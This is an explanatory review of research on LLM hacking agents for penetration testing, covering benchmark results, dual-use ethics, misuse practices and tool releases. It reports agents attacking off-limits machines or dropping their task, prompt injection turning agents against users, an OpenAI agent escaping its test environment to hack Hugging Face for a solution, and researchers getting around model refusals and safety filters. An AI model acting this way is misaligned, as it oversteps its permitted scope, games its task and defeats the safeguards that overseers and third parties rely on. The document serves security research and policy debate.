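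Peng and colleagues compared 13 specialised systems on a common set of CTF-style challenges, mostly with the same DeepSeek model. Three simple single-agent designs ranked among the top six on the easy and medium tasks. Two general programming assistants, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, scored 69 and 72 with only short instructions, higher than most of the specialised systems. Some additions lowered performance. One system's score rose from 42 to 57 when the researchers removed its library of hacking knowledge, because the library often returned passages that didn't fit the target.

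Dos Santos got the opposite result on GOAD itself in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026). With an elaborate harness called NeuroSploit, models covered 96 to 100 per cent of the attack paths he tested for, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over all three domains in 134 minutes. Without it, three Claude models covered 21 to 54 per cent and made 3.2 times as many false claims of success. But NeuroSploit contains 22 specialised agents and seven ready-made attack sequences for Active Directory, which match many of the weaknesses planted in GOAD, so a high coverage score partly reflects what its developers had already written down. His agents also started with a working login, unlike Happe and Cito's.

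These results can be reconciled. An intruder needs only one working route to the domain, and a strong model can often find one with little help. A company that pays for a test wants to know about as many routes as possible, and a checklist of known attacks still helps with that. Small models also benefit from more guidance, as the Linux experiments showed.

Happe and Cito give two further reasons to keep a harness, both of which apply however skilled the model is. The harness can check or block commands before they run. It can also keep the agent's program and logs on a separate computer, so that the agent can't alter the record of what it did.

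### A 32-step attack

Happe and colleagues also cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Happe and colleagues consider comparable, in the same month.

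A 32-step attack meets the review's demand for chained steps instead of clean single ones, because the attacker has to build on the results of earlier steps. It also lets testers record how far a failed attempt got. But the review favoured adding defenders who react, and completing the steps doesn't by itself show that a model could get past people who notice the intrusion and disconnect a machine.

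## Happe's views on who gains from automated hacking, 2023–2026

Security testers and criminals can both use an agent that takes over a company network for a few dollars an hour. Researchers call technology that serves both defence and attack *dual use*, and Happe has had to justify publishing such technology since his first experiment with GPT-3.5.

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito compared their script to open-source security tools. Commercial vendors try to vet their customers, while anyone can download an open tool, but attackers use both. Happe and Cito thought it "not feasible" to restrict language models to supervised services, because people could run models on their own computers and Meta's restricted LLaMA model had already leaked. They expected little help from the law because rules on trade in dual-use goods are poorly suited to software.

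In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Happe, Kaplan and Cito also argued that defenders needed to understand what language models could do because criminals already used them. They said that models run locally, outside any provider's control, were not yet good enough to be dangerous. The Llama3 models' weak scores supported this second claim, but it was also the one that progress was most likely to overturn.

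Happe also hopes that automation will bring security tests to organisations that cannot afford professionals. Happe and Cito raised this possibility in their Active Directory study, and in November 2025 Happe named small firms and non-profits as the likely beneficiaries. He thinks agents could start with simple networks and easily found weaknesses, and could help train novices. In his profile for the Open Source Initiative, he says that open-source security tools raise "the collective security for all of us". By March 2026 he was less sure of the outcome. He wrote that he wanted to help professionals, not replace them, but asked what full automation would do to their jobs and to the balance between attackers and defenders.

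### Why language models suit the work

In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (July 2025), Happe and Cito tried to explain why the agents worked so well. They argue that much of a penetration tester's job is pattern-matching, which language models are good at. Over 90 per cent of the world's thousand largest companies use Active Directory, so testers meet the same mistakes repeatedly. A tester who finds a setting that is ten years out of date will guess that the rest of the network is just as old and choose attacks to match. Such patterns appear in the models' training data, which includes many public walkthroughs of hacking exercises.

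Language models also cope with uncertainty. A failed attack can crash a server or lock an account, and a conventional program then uses outdated information about the network until someone corrects it. A language model can ignore the outdated information. If the model invents a fact, the harm is limited, because trying it out resembles a human tester's guess. The model's maker has also already paid for the training, and each new version includes knowledge of newer attacks that testers would otherwise have to add to their tools themselves.

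Happe and Cito call these explanations speculation and base them partly on Happe's thirteen years as a tester. Their account fits a later result, in which the small model that Happe's group trained failed only on the type of weakness it had not practised. The account covers known weaknesses better than new ones. Happe and Cito mention the researcher Sean Heelan, who had OpenAI's o3 search part of the Linux kernel for a particular type of flaw. The model found a previously unknown one, but in only 8 of 100 runs.

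Unreliability is one of many obstacles they list. In their own network tests, some models attacked machines that their instructions put off limits, and in one case a model dropped its task to work on an unrelated security problem. Someone can also plant instructions in text that an agent reads, a trick known as *prompt injection*, and turn the agent against its owner or a stranger. It is also unclear who would be liable if an agent disrupted a power plant during a test.

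Happe and Cito also discuss energy use, but they miscalculate. They cite an estimate that a vegan diet offsets 400,000 ChatGPT queries a year, and say that an agent running day and night would make about 145,000. At their stated rate of 165.75 queries an hour, it would make about 1.45 million, more than three times the offset.

They found no safeguard that could distinguish a tester from a criminal, since both use the same techniques. Even so, they warned against using safety as a reason to put ethical prototypes inside "walled-gardens" and sell access later.

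### How other researchers treat misuse

Papers on hacking agents often mention the danger of misuse. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 to see whether the researchers had done anything about it. This is the latest version of a review first posted in June 2025 under another title. They found 35 of the papers in the Scopus database and 19 among works that cite two of the field's earliest papers. Happe scored each paper on eleven points taken from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computer research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Two language models repeated the scoring as a check.

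| What the authors report | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Protecting the test environment from the agent | 49 |
| Recognising possible misuse | 31 |
| Publishing their code | 21 |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards without telling its provider | 9 |
| Taking a concrete step against misuse | 8 |
| Publishing attack prompts but not the full code | 6 |
| Expecting better models to make misuse worse | 2 |

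Concrete steps include restricting access to the code for security reasons and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Happe and Cito's main finding is the ratio of 31 papers to 8. It depends on a strict definition, which excludes withholding code without giving a reason and general advice on securing systems. On their most generous reading, 52 papers recognise the danger and 38 do something about it. The review covers only what authors wrote down, so some may have taken precautions they didn't report.

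Happe and Cito also criticize their own group, which wrote five of the papers. *Getting pwn'd by AI* is among the nine with an unreported bypass, because the group had changed its wording to reduce GPT-3.5's refusals. Happe and Cito now advise researchers to report such bypasses to the provider, as they would report a software flaw. They doubt that the new conference rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by discussing harm without preventing any.

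In the latest version of the review, 39 papers also cite the shortage of testers or wider access to testing as a reason to build these agents, while only 8 cite preparing defenders. This is evidence against the common view that preparing defenders is the main motive, a claim for which Happe and colleagues cite an earlier version of the review in their July 2026 ethics paper.

### Why agents might favour attackers

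That ethics paper, written with Jasmin Wachter of the University of Klagenfurt, is Happe's most pessimistic publication. Happe and colleagues argue that hacking agents differ from older tools because their behaviour, impact and users are *indeterminate*, meaning that nobody can define their limits in advance.

An agent may act differently in every run, while a conventional scanner gives much the same result each time. The agent's explanation for an action may also be something the model made up afterwards. Its possible impact is much wider, too. Someone who writes an exploit for a single flaw can warn the software's maker before publishing it, but someone who writes an agent has nobody in particular to warn, because the agent looks for whatever flaws it can find. People without training can now have a model write attack tools for them, skipping the years in which testers learn the craft and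 its ethics.

Older tools had some of these properties, but Happe and colleagues argue that other limits made up for them. Nobody can predict what a fuzzer will find, but running one takes skill and equipment, and its findings do no damage by themselves. A network scanner can cause a disaster in a power plant, but few people can reach the plant's network. Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, gave many more people the means to attack, but its developers selected the exploits and a human chose each target. Agents loosen all three limits at once, so none can make up for the others. Since attacks also cost less than defence, Happe and colleagues conclude that attackers will gain in the short term, even if cheap testing eventually helps defenders.

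The argument about limits shows why agents are hard to control, but it doesn't establish who benefits, because unpredictable tools are a nuisance to criminals too. The conclusion depends mainly on the claim about costs, for which the evidence is mixed.

The most direct figure on who gains comes from research on fake bug reports that cause automated repair programs to add new flaws. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated checks caught only around 62 per cent of the fakes. These findings concern only one type of attack.

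Happe and colleagues discuss cURL at greater length. It is a networking program on billions of devices, and its developers used to pay for reports of security flaws. Historically, about 15 per cent of reports were valid, but the share fell to 5 per cent in 2025 as the project received a flood of AI-generated reports. It stopped paying in early 2026. Later the reports improved so much that its maintainers were "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". The bad reports wasted defenders' time, but their senders probably wanted the reward and weren't trying to break into anything. The good reports also take time to review, but they help the project fix real flaws.

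The Firefox figures suggest that defenders gain. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 fixes in a single release. However, Anthropic had restricted access to that model, and few organisations combine such access with engineers who can write the fixes and a system for delivering them, as Mozilla does.

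As evidence on the other side, Happe and colleagues cite three incidents from reports published in July 2026. In the first documented case of its kind, an agent ran the JadePuffer ransomware operation from start to finish. In another, someone used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's finance ministry. The third involved no criminal: an OpenAI agent taking a security test broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solution instead of solving the task. These cases show that agents can carry out real attacks, but they are little evidence of how common such attacks are.

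This evidence supports the conclusion that attackers gain first against organisations that are slow to repair their systems, which is narrower than the conclusion Happe and colleagues draw. Many of the small firms and non-profits that Happe hopes to help are probably among them. They could learn about their weaknesses from a cheap test, but they would still have to pay someone to fix them.

### Who is responsible

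If an agent does damage, Happe and colleagues hold its user responsible first. In their view, a person who delegates a task remains responsible for foreseeable results, unless the model or tool contained hidden malicious instructions. Their advice does not address criminals, who would ignore it.

On tool-makers' responsibility, Happe and colleagues start from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed responsibility, which by default holds everyone who helped cause a harm fully responsible, whatever they intended. They test this with a thought experiment. A tool-maker gives a hacking agent the best available safeguards to keep it to its permitted targets. Later the user swaps in a newer model, or the provider upgrades the old one, and the new model gets round the safeguards even though the tool itself has not changed. They argue that the tool-maker still helped cause the harm,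 but deserves less blame if nobody could have foreseen it.

The condition about foresight is hard to meet in 2026. Happe and Cito designed Cochise so that researchers can easily swap models. They expect models to keep improving and want ethics statements to consider future ones. A tool-maker may not know how a later model will escape, but can foresee that a stronger one will arrive and that users will install it. Fewer tool-makers therefore qualify for the excuse in the thought experiment with each generation of models.

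Model-makers share the responsibility if they were careless, and more clearly if they deliberately optimised a model for harm.

### Open weights, regulation and jobs

Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models in general, because defenders can inspect them and use them without anyone's permission. But for models with offensive capability, they recommend that developers keep the weights closed and offer *structured access*, a service that checks customers' identities and can monitor, log and refuse requests. In 2023 Happe and Cito dismissed supervised services as unworkable because people can run models locally. That objection still applies, and it has grown stronger as local models have improved. But the most capable models are mostly closed, so restrictions could still slow attackers.

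Structured access also hinders defenders. After the breach, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked this, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Happe and colleagues also worry about who controls access. In May 2026, American companies made over 52 per cent of the models used through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, and Chinese companies made over 35 per cent. The researchers want public funding for models trained outside these two countries.

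They advise researchers to test at least two models, keep logs and publish a safety review of the harness. Outside isolated testbeds, a human should oversee the agent. Human oversight protects against accidents but not against criminals, who can approve every attack. Defenders should remove software they don't need and prepare for more bug reports, and governments should support the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

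Happe and colleagues want international regulation that explicitly exempts research. They point to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement whose member states added intrusion software to its list in 2013. Researchers protested that the change made it harder to share flaws across borders, and negotiators later narrowed the controls. The European Union's AI Act already exempts research, but Happe and colleagues are unsure whether the exemption applies once someone releases an agent as open source.

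Happe and his colleagues have also become more pessimistic about jobs. In November 2025, Happe described agents as possible trainers for beginners. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues warn that if agents do the simple work, beginners will lose the tasks they now learn on, and the profession will eventually run short of people who can supervise the agents. They propose new training routes but have no data on whether junior testers are already losing work.

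### Releasing their own tools

Happe and his co-authors have published hackingBuddyGPT, Cochise and many attack logs. In the Cochise paper, Happe and Cito defend such releases by arguing that the ability to attack lies in the models rather than in their small harness. They admit that readable code also helps criminals, but say that criminals typically use ready-made tools instead of building their own.

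This is fairly convincing for Cochise, since a competent programmer could write a similar 630-line program. But a published harness is a ready-made tool, and whoever attacked the Thai ministry used an open-source one.

The defence is weaker for the work on small models. Probst and colleagues made small models that were given hints much better at hacking, mainly by improving the harness. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused, so they used a version with the safety filter removed. They acknowledge that their work could make misuse easier, and they give defenders specific advice, such as planting fake weaknesses to waste a repetitive agent's time.

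The defence fails altogether for the model that Happe's group trained, because the researchers gave it the ability themselves. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, the retitled latest version of their training study, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) release the model, the training data and the code. They justify the release on other grounds, saying that the model practised only on documented weaknesses, that they ran the experiments in isolated containers, and that the release helps others to check the results and do defensive research. The containers protected only the experiment, not the public, and Happe and Cito criticise the same shortcoming in other people's papers. The release also conflicts with the advice to keep offensive models closed, which Happe and Cito had signed in July.

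A better defence of the release is that it adds little to what attackers can already download. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than the group's model in the same tests, although it needs far more memory than a consumer graphics card has. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google that does fit on such a card, reached 80.8 per cent without special training, compared with 93.3 per cent for the group's model. The group's model also does only one job, on a machine the attacker has already entered. The training method may matter more than the model itself, because Normann and colleagues recommend it for other security tasks whose success a program can check.

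Local models appeal to testers because they are private. This privacy also protects criminals who run them, because no provider can notice an attack or cut off their access.
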